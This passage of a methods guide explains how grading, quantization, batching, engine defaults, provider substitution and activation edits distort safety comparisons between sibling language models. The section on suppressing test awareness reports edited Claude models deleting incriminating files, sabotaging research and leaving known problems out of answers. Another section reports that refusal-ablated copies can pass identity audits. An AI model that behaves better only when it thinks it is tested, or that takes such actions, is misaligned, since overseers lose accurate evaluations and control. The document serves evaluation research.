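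An error that affects both siblings equally does less damage than one that affects them differently. Write π for the true refusal rate, s for the share of refusals that the grader recognises, and c for the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out. The measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Suppose both siblings refuse 60% of requests and the grader never mistakes another answer for a refusal (c = 1). If the grader recognises 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, the measured rates are 54% and 48%, a 6-point fall caused entirely by the grader. If it instead recognised 80% of both siblings' refusals, it would shrink a true fall of 10 points to 8, but it could not create a fall or reverse one.

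In Abbas and colleagues' results, refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits when counted with the corrected phrase search. Harmful compliance rose by about 2.6 points, little more than half of that fall. About 1.0 point came from harmless answers that weren't refusals. The other 1.1 points, about a quarter of the measured fall, came from the grader missing answers that people would still call refusals.

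These corrected figures also have wide uncertainty. The two people agreed only moderately (kappa 0.38) before they settled their differences. The calculation also assumes that the errors in each group of similar answers are the same at both precisions. If the true rate of harmful answers within those groups were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise would disappear, and 100 labelled answers are too few to rule this out. But all the graders found a fall in refusals, which is good evidence for the direction of that change.

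On multiple-choice tests, the measured effect of quantization can also depend on how answers are scored. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at spotting false answers by 9.8 points when they scored each answer's text separately, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model had to choose a letter. This was partly because quantization changed which position in the list the models tended to choose.

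Graders' results can also differ much more on harmful answers than on needless refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B from two judge models. The rates of refusing harmless prompts were 8.61% and 8.71%, while the rates of complying with harmful prompts were 0.11% and 1.12%. If each judge had graded a different version of the model, that tenfold difference would look like a serious loss of safety.

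### Batching flips few refusals

Kadadekar also wrote *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, which tests the same prompts alone and in batches. In its first experiment, with three small models, automated scoring found that batching changed 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ability tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting for these errors lowers the safety figure to roughly 0.16%, but that estimate depends on one person's judgement.

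A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than ability. Between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model. Among those changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The scoring was automated, so some of these changes are probably scoring errors.

The third experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected a change smaller than 4.7 points, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had run together. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 made the answer less safe. That pattern deserves a larger test, but 31 cases are too few to guide how anyone runs a service.

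Batching can matter more when a model calculates at low precision. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B the same 520 harmful instructions in two orders, which changed which prompts were batched together. At 16 bits, 92% of the answers stayed identical and one refusal label changed. In the 8-bit format, which rounds the numbers passing through the model as well as its weights, only 4% stayed identical and 35 labels changed. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the estimated effect of quantization was similar in both orders (9.2 and 10.0 points). A researcher who studies individual prompts at 8 bits could still mistake a batching effect for an effect of quantization. NF4 showed almost no such problem in a multiple-choice test, because it compresses only the weights and calculates at 16 bits.

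Given these sizes, Kadadekar's advice to test quantization before batching is sensible. Checking the engine's defaults should come before both, because it takes only a few minutes.

### Choose a remedy

The easiest remedy is to run every model version on the same release of one inference engine, with the same precision, quantization method and settings. If an earlier paper doesn't name its engine, Pape and colleagues recommend rerunning its baseline rather than copying the published score.

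An engine's defaults can affect two siblings differently even when both run on that engine. Ollama's repetition penalty lowered one model's score on the maths test by 11.67 points and didn't lower another's. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers longer or more repetitive, the penalty could lower the fine-tuned copy's score more than the original's. Setting every option explicitly and then repeating the comparison on a second engine is safer. If the difference between the siblings holds on both engines, the engine probably didn't cause it.

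Batch-invariant kernels can prevent batch size from changing a model's output. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that batching seemed to have changed, all on one version of vLLM. Batching changed 22 of the labels with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones, which is strong evidence that the order of addition caused those changes.

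These kernels are slower. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the speed fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads the batches to a constant shape, so that the GPU splits the sums the same way each time. Deterministic output also requires the scheduler and the cache to supply the kernels with the same input each time, as *Vosti* (2026) points out.

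Speed matters less for a safety test than for a public service, so a laboratory can often accept the slowdown from deterministic kernels. Sending one request at a time prevents other requests from affecting the results, but it may not make them repeatable. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, Qwen3 Thinking 30B's science score on vLLM had a spread of 2.56 points across seeds, even with greedy decoding and single requests.

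Higher precision makes rounding less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Around a score of 20, adjacent values in a 32-bit format are 8,192 times closer together than in float16. But the weights take up twice as much memory, and not every engine supports the format. Higher precision also doesn't change the effect of an added token or a repetition penalty. Raising the precision for only one sibling would create a new difference between the models.

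Repeated runs show how much an answer varies by chance. *The Instability of Safety* found that, depending on the model, 18% to 28% of harmful prompts got a refusal under some seeds and temperatures and compliance under others. Repetition can't reveal a wrong default setting, so it is most useful once the sibling models share an engine and settings and the researcher can compare their answers prompt by prompt.

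### A repeatable score may not describe real use

Deterministic inference is the right choice for tracing a cause because the same test gives the same result, so a researcher who changes one setting knows that any change in the output came from it. It doesn't show how often a model will refuse in deployment, where services usually sample tokens at random and run on busy servers, often with quantized weights.

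Greedy decoding can exaggerate or hide a difference between siblings. Suppose one choice of token decides whether a model refuses. If the probability of refusing a prompt is 50.4% for the original and 49.6% for the fine-tuned copy, greedy decoding shows a complete reversal. If the probability falls from 99% to 60%, both models refuse under greedy decoding, although a user would get a harmful answer from the copy in 40% of attempts, compared with 1% from the original.

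Even a small chance of compliance matters when an attacker can try again. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A deterministic test would record a refusal all ten times. Deterministic runs are still useful for finding why siblings differ, although *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference in general. It is better to use them to locate a difference, then estimate its size from many sampled answers on the engine, precision and batch settings that users will get.

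## Check what a hosted service is running

Researchers who test a model through a company's service usually can't see its engine, precision or settings, which they could keep fixed if they ran the model themselves. They request a model by name, and the provider chooses the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the filters, and whether one model or several handle the incoming requests. Choosing a dated snapshot fixes at most the weights. The provider can also change any of these without disclosing when.

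In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite Anthropic's 2025 account of three faults in Claude Sonnet 4's service, in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. In their own trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but a new attempt the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change to the service. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web page that gives no control over sampling, so ordinary randomness explains the result just as well.

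### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that Claude had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company's API and the software that runs the models were unaffected.

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. The second was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words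 in most final answers.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort for Opus 4.6 | Deletion bug | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 3 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in late February and again on 30 March would probably get a lower score the second time. The whole difference would come from two simultaneous changes in the running conditions, though the obvious conclusion would be that Anthropic had replaced or weakened the model. A third test on 12 April would show a recovery, which might look like a new set of weights.

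A comparison between two models could also go wrong in the same weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day it added the word limits. In one of its evaluations, those limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Suppose that Opus 4.6 solves 70% of a set of tasks on 14 April, that Opus 4.7 would solve 71% under the same conditions, and that the word limits lower each score by 3 points. A researcher who tests Opus 4.7 on 17 April gets 68% and reports a 2-point decline, although the new weights are 1 point better. Testing both models on 17 April would give 67% and 68%, which shows the correct 1-point difference. The researcher would also have to set the reasoning effort by hand, because Claude Code now uses a higher default for Opus 4.7 than for other models.

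Running the same tasks through the API would also have helped, because a score that fell in the product but held steady in the API would suggest that something in the product caused the drop.

Anthropic had far better access than any outsider, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the complaints. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Many staff were using a different build from the one customers had. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic was measuring coding quality rather than safety, but most safety benchmarks would also have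 missed the deletion bug because they open a fresh session for every prompt.

### The app or the developer interface

API tests may not show how the model behaves for most users, even though none of the three changes affected the API. Most people use the app, where the company may add a system prompt and filters that a developer's request doesn't get.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results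 on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on claude.ai than in the API without a system prompt, though that test had nothing to do with voting. The nonprofit also replied with the right kind of evidence, by asking the same questions through a different interface. "Comparable" is vague enough to cover a gap of several points, but hardly one big enough to explain an error rate of one in three, so the interface is probably not the main reason for Claude's errors.

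The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes an earlier election test that also used developer interfaces. Experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. The testers acknowledged that the chatbots' web pages don't always give the same answers as the developer interfaces, but pointed out that chatbots and other services are built on these interfaces. That justifies a claim about what developers get, but a claim about what voters read requires a test of the web pages they use.

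### One open model, many providers

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, ran several open models on the GPQA science test through different providers and averaged four runs. Every model's score differed between providers. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in benchmark results, especially for open models.

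Many of the causes were plain faults. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b therefore performed the same there at low, medium and high effort, and a study of effort on Bedrock would have wrongly shown that reasoning makes no difference. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so the problem is greatest just after a release, when most people want results.

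Some of these gaps reflect failed requests rather than worse answers, because Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong, which it doesn't do in its regular benchmarking. The test is also small. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosted services in the last quarter of 2025. Listed prices for popular models mostly stayed within 5% of the developer's own. Speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied much more. The share of slow responses was below 0.3% at some providers and close to 5% at others. Some providers reported a request as successful but returned an empty reply or an error message in place of the answer. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between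 providers and so has an interest in showing that providers differ. They did not measure the quality of the answers or check which weights the providers were serving.

Faults like these can distort a safety score in either direction. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and complies with 20%, but a provider returns empty replies to a random tenth of the requests. Counting refusals then gives 72%, which makes the model look 8 points less safe, while counting harmful answers gives 18%, which makes it look 2 points safer. The tester needs to count empty, cut-off and failed replies separately and send those requests again. A long jailbreak may also fail at one provider only because it exceeds that provider's limit on prompt length.

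### Test whether two sets of replies match

These studies took the provider's word for which model was running. Checking it takes a reference, such as the downloaded weights run on the tester's own machine, and a way to decide whether the endpoint's replies could have come from the same source. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the method as follows:

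1. Choose ten prompts and collect ten replies to each from the endpoint and ten from the reference, with the same temperature and length limit.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, character by character, and record the share of positions where they agree. Call this similarity k.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy, where x stands for the endpoint's replies and y for the reference's:

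   MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

4. Pool the replies, relabel them at random as "endpoint" or "reference", and compute the statistic again. Do this 500 times.
5. Reject the claim that the two match if fewer than 5% of the relabelled sets give a value as large as the real one.

The statistic is zero on average when the sources are the same, because replies then resemble each other equally within and between the two sets. It grows as the sources diverge. For example, if a prompt's answer is a single letter, the endpoint might answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the reference gives each letter half the time. Two endpoint replies then agree with probability 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), two reference replies with probability 0.5, and an endpoint reply and a reference reply with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.08.

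According to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models did not match the developer's weights. If every endpoint had matched and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two would have failed. So most of the 11 really differed from the developer's weights, though the test doesn't show why.

A flagged difference can have a trivial cause. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, this method flagged it in every trial because the service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the method flagged 21% of trials, not far from the 14% for the same model on another graphics card in their own laboratory.

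### Other tests, and what they need

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that takes one reply per prompt from the endpoint. For each of 100 prompts, the tester also generates 100 replies from the reference weights. Every reply gets a score based on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood. The tester then finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction r between 0 and 1. If the endpoint runs the same model, r is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from that pattern, with the n fractions sorted from smallest to largest:

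ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The test was good at detecting a hidden system prompt written to jailbreak the model, and it detected fine-tuning within the first pass through the data. It was weak on quantized copies. Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over every possible share of substituted requests and got 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models. For 8-bit copies the average was 5% to 13%, hardly better than the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. Missing 8-bit copies is less worrying for safety than the low rates suggest, since these copies kept nearly all their refusals in the studies by Kadadekar and by Abbas and colleagues.

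Bruckner's method works without access to a model's weights. It repeatedly prompts an endpoint for a random number, colour, animal or coin flip, and compares the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. Models favour some answers over others, and the favourites differ between models. When prompted for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47. With all 40 combinations of question and language, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones.

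That rate is less useful when substitution is rare. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the method catches about 46 of them but also flags about 69 that serve the right one, so about 60% of its flags are false. The false claims in Bruckner's trials also named other models in the census, which are generally easier to tell apart than a model and its own fine-tuned copy.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea, using five multiple-choice prompts and a significance test. An audit costs less than five US cents for each of the four models priced in the paper.

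| Method | Reference the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, as Zhu and colleagues ran it | Replies from a trusted copy | 100 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, run locally, with token probabilities and 10,000 replies | 100 |
| Single-token method (Bruckner) | Replies from a trusted endpoint | 120 for a 10.6% error rate, about 600 for 7.3% |
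| Multiple-choice method (Miao and colleagues) | 5,000 stored replies from a trusted endpoint | 250 |

The rank-based test gets the most information from each request when the model is open. Only methods that work from text are an option for a closed model. The trusted endpoint for a closed model is usually the developer's own, in which case these methods can check a reseller but not the developer.

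### When an honest provider fails

All four methods compare an endpoint with one reference setup, but an honest provider may use a different one. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Miao and colleagues changed only the settings of DeepSeek Flash, and their test rejected it at least 99% of the time when they requested answers in lowercase or in JSON. They say the test can't distinguish a substituted model from other changes in the service.

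*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection systematically for services that sell programming agents. Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate setups that varied the sampling settings, system prompt, precision and whether reasoning was on. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test both flagged every audit of the honest service with reasoning turned off. Collecting more data increased false alarms, because any real difference in settings becomes statistically significant with enough replies. When Lu and colleagues tested their own measurements against the default setup alone, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold. Simply tolerating larger differences doesn't work either, because some legitimate changes altered the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a 4-bit copy did.

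Their solution is to make the permitted setups part of the claim. The tester collects reference data for each one, computes a p-value for each, and rejects the provider's claim only if every setup is rejected:

reject if max(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) ≤ 0.05

An honest provider is using one of the m setups. The test flags a provider only if it rejects all m, and it rejects the setup actually in use at most 5% of the time. CertClaim also combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent works through a task and how it answers separate probe questions, and a single setup has to account for all of it.

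CertClaim's false alarm rate was not significantly above 5% in any of 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, although the measured rate was 7.1% in one. Model Equality Testing met this standard in 1 of 18 combinations, and the rank-based test in 0 of 13. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes on average. It often missed models made by blending the claimed model's weights with a sibling model's. A provider that recognised half of the probe questions and sent them to the real model could also hide a 4-bit copy in 85% of audits.

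Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Their reasoning is that a different temperature or system prompt shifts all the replies together, while occasional substitution leaves a few replies that look odd on their own. For each reply they compute

z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √Σ variance

where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives a token, and the sums run over the tokens of the reply. They choose the temperature that brings the z values closest to balancing around zero, which absorbs most of the shared shift, and count the replies that still exceed 3. The endpoint fails if the count is higher than honest setups normally produce. They set that limit by simulating 16 to 19 setups and taking the most lenient result.

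API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. On short replies, under the same lenient limits, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test caught none of the main substitutes. But on long replies, API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release, even when that deployment handled a quarter of requests. Only documentation and a short probe supported treating the 26 endpoints as honest, because outsiders could not inspect them.

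Both methods depend on a complete list of legitimate setups. When Mei and colleagues omitted repetition and presence penalties from their list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. A longer list protects more honest providers from false alarms but also makes dishonest ones harder to catch.

A customer who pays for a named model wants the test to ignore reasoning mode and system prompt. Someone comparing the safety of two sibling models wants the test to detect those settings, because hidden differences in them could produce a false result. API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that added its own system prompt in 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. That may be a false alarm for the customer, but the safety tester needs to know about the added prompt. The older tests against a single reference are therefore still useful in safety work, as long as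 the tester takes a failure to mean that something differs, not that the provider cheated.

### What a pass says about safety

A pass means the replies to the test prompts did not differ detectably from the reference on that day. API-TAIL's limits allowed five to eight odd replies in 200. A provider that sends 1% of requests to another model would add about two odd replies and nearly always pass.

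The prompts are a bigger limitation. Most of these audits use harmless questions, and Bruckner left refusals out of the comparison so that changes to a provider's safety layer would not affect it. A filter that acts only on harmful requests has no effect on a request to name a colour, so an endpoint can pass the audit with the filter on or off. If Anthropic was right about the election test, confirming that the weights were Claude's would not have revealed the missing safeguards.

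The weights themselves can differ in whether the model refuses requests, which is the difference that matters here. Lu and colleagues tested several substitutes, including a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals ablated. After they recalibrated Model Equality Testing to accept all nine legitimate setups, it did worse than chance at telling this copy from the original. Evidence from ordinary programming tasks exposed the copy in only 22.5% of small audits, but in all audits four times as large. The full CertClaim method, which includes probe questions, detected it every time. A model stripped of its refusals can therefore pass a reputable identity test, depending on which test the auditor chose.

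The direct way to check is to send the safety prompts themselves to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, then compare the refusal rates. This takes more requests than an identity test. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 680 independent replies from each side. Using the same prompts on both sides can reduce that number. The comparison measures the combined effect of the weights, settings and filters, which is what users of the service experience.

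For a closed model, there is no trusted copy outside the company. The tester can still check whether the service stayed the same during the study by sending a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts at the start, middle and end. Alternating requests between the two siblings, instead of testing them in different weeks, exposes both to any change the provider makes. Alternating doesn't help when a change applies to only one sibling, so each needs its own repeated set of prompts.

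## Judge a comparison with an ablated or patched copy

In an ablation, the researcher edits one part of a model and tests it with and without the edit on the same machine. The comparison seems unusually clean because both versions share their training, tokenizer and template, and no provider can change the service partway through. The main risk is that the edit changes more than its target.

For each token it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers can find a concept's direction by comparing activations on texts that involve the concept with activations on matched texts that don't. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into a sum of recognisable features, each with its own direction. They then suppress the chosen direction while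 the model runs.

If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the direction may drive refusal. But the edit may also have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer write a coherent refusal, or changed the wording of refusals so that the grader misses them. The direction may also combine refusal with a related behaviour, such as general caution, so that suppressing it changes both.

### Four controls for an edit

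The easiest control is to run the model through the activation-editing software with the edit set to zero. The baseline score often comes from a different engine, and any change from that score in the zero-edit run comes from the switch in software.

Next comes a random edit of equal size, which shows how much any disturbance that large would change the behaviour. With these two controls, the apparent effect of an ablation splits into three parts:

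M(target) − M(original) = [M(target) − M(random)] + [M(random) − M(zero)] + [M(zero) − M(original)]

In an invented example, the refusal rates might be:

| Version tested | Refusal rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original model on the usual engine | 92% | |
| Original in the editing software, edit of size zero | 90% | −2 points, from the software |
| Average of the random edits | 84% | −6 points, from disturbing the model at all |
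| Edit to the suspected refusal direction | 40% | −44 points, specific to this direction |

The researcher should credit the direction with 44 points rather than 52. The researcher also needs nineteen random edits instead of one to bring the chance of a false result down to 1 in 20, as with the random shuffles in an ancestry test.

Directions for real but unrelated concepts make a stricter control than random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, with any given direction the model uses, so even a large edit along it may do little damage.

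Because the target edit can still do more damage than the random ones, the researcher also has to measure general ability. In a 2024 study of feature steering, Anthropic varied the strength of its edits from −20 to 20. Ability held up between −5 and 5 for every feature it tested and fell significantly outside that range. A safe range doesn't always exist, and when a behaviour disappears only as the model breaks down, the ablation can't show what drives it. The forum post *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes a feature linked to murder in a 27-billion-parameter model. No edit strength brought the murder rate close to zero without breaking many of the responses. The post attributes this to the model's size, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed much more coherent in similar experiments.

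The last control is to restore the component, as geneticists do with a deleted gene. The behaviour should then return to its level under the zero-size edit, and if it doesn't, something else changed. This control is most useful when the edit altered stored weights, because researchers can simply switch off an edit that is applied only while the model runs. A related test adds the component to a sibling model that never showed the behaviour. If the behaviour then appears, the component can cause it, though the original model may not have relied on that component.

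### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this effect by ablation. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files. In more than 80% of them, the unedited model said it was being tested, and it never took a misaligned action in any of the 100.

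Anthropic then suppressed directions related to fiction, simulation and testing. Each edit made the model mention testing significantly less often. The most effective edits raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%. Most edits produced a rate between 1% and 5%, or no misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic edited ten random features by the same amount, which reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions.

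The strongest edits produced eight or nine bad actions, while the ten controls produced none. This is good evidence that those edits did more than disturb the model. The weaker results deserve less trust because 1% is a single scenario. The controls also matched only some of the edits in size. Anthropic gave all its autoencoder features a standard size, but four other directions, derived from pairs of sentences, kept their own sizes.

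One of those four produced the card's main example. The edited model did its routine work, then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have degraded the model's reasoning. It also couldn't rule out that some directions combine recognising tests with behaving ethically, though it thought this less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

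The effect of the edits varied with the test and the snapshot. They produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 trials in scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in scenarios about financial crime. They also had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot than on the final one. The claim that recognising tests restrains "the model" is therefore too broad, even when it covers only snapshots from one model's development.

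Anthropic also looked for the same link without editing the model. It collected ten answers from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 prompts and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the activity of the suspected features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence, but damage from an edit can't explain this result.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, and this time the controls had effects of their own.

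| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 single prompts | 200 simulated audits |
| Control edits | Ten random autoencoder features | Directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving |
| Misaligned behaviour under the control edits | None | Increased, but less than under the target edits |
| Damage to the output | Anthropic adjusted the strength to limit it and excluded garbled answers | Measurable for every direction |

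With Opus 4.8, edits about trains partly reproduced the effect of suppressing the target concept. Someone comparing only the edited and unedited models would have attributed the whole effect to that concept. One control reduced mentions of testing about as much as the target edits did. Anthropic left another control out of its chart of output quality because the damage was extreme. Leaving it out makes the chart easier to read but hides how much harm an arbitrary edit of that size can do.

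The extra misbehaviour in Opus 4.8 is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that recognising a test makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. But an edit that weakened the connection between the model's reasoning and its answer would produce much the same behaviour.

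The experiment also contained a hidden difference, which Anthropic found and disclosed. The model that ran the audits had a coding tool in the unedited runs but not in the edited ones. Anthropic therefore ran the unedited model with and without the tool, and the scores differed by no more than noise. An edit of size zero, run in the same set-up as the other edits, would have controlled for this difference without a separate check.

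In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes reading the model's internal states instead of suppressing them. For example, a tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that an early snapshot's activations encoded the fact that it had never run a simulation whose results it was reporting. Reading activations can't damage the model, but it can't show that an internal state caused the behaviour.

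### Compare the insides of two siblings

An ablation tests a direction that the researcher already suspects. Other tools search for whatever differs between two siblings. A simple one works on the scores that the models give to possible next tokens. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the new model and its predecessor:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

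Setting α to 0 gives the new model, −1 gives the old one, and 1 doubles the difference between them. The amplified model recognised tests more often and earlier, and was blunter with users. Amplification can bring out behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test, but it also enlarges every hidden difference between the two models, including one caused by a different template or precision.

A crosscoder looks at activations instead. It is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two siblings at once, so that both share one list of concepts. For a given text, each concept j has a single strength fⱼ but two directions, one for each sibling. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations by adding up the active concepts:

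base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a concept's base direction has length zero, the concept contributes nothing to the base model's activations. Researchers took such concepts to be unique to the chat-tuned model, and therefore to be products of chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them exist in both models. The mistake came from the way the crosscoder learned to use few concepts, which was to pay a penalty proportional to

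fⱼ × (length of dⱼ(base) + length of dⱼ(chat))

This penalty creates two artefacts. In *complete shrinkage*, a concept that is weak in the base model disappears from the base model's side of the list. Suppose the concept contributes 1 to the chat model and 0.15 to the base model, and the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times the length. The best length is the true contribution minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.8 and the base direction gets zero, so a shared concept looks unique to the chat model.

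In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder lists one shared concept twice, once for each sibling model. The penalty is the same for one entry with two directions as for two entries with one direction each, so it doesn't favor keeping the concept in a single entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of concepts, each listed as unique to one of the two models, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

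They proposed a check called Latent Scaling. For each apparently unique concept, it finds the multiple β of the chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Applying the check separately to what the crosscoder rebuilt and what it missed shows which artefact occurred. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active concepts and doesn't penalise length, so listing a concept twice uses up two places.

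To test whether the corrected list mattered for behaviour, they added chat-specific concepts to the activations of the base version of a small Gemma model. They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat version and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. They tested the 3,176 concepts ranked as most specific to the chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the answer, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half until Latent Scaling re-ranked the concepts.

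The correction works, but the list is still incomplete. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues also couldn't tell a new concept from an old one that chat training had made active in new situations. About 40% of the chat-only concepts were active mainly on the chat template's tokens, so researchers who give two sibling models different templates could easily mistake the effect of the template for that of training.

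Crosscoders also tend to overlook small changes, because rebuilding the many shared concepts reduces the error more. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the list for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly unique concepts but usually produced more false positives. They argue that this is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing something is worse than flagging too much. It is less suitable for explaining what a particular fine-tune did, because each false positive could lead to a false explanation.

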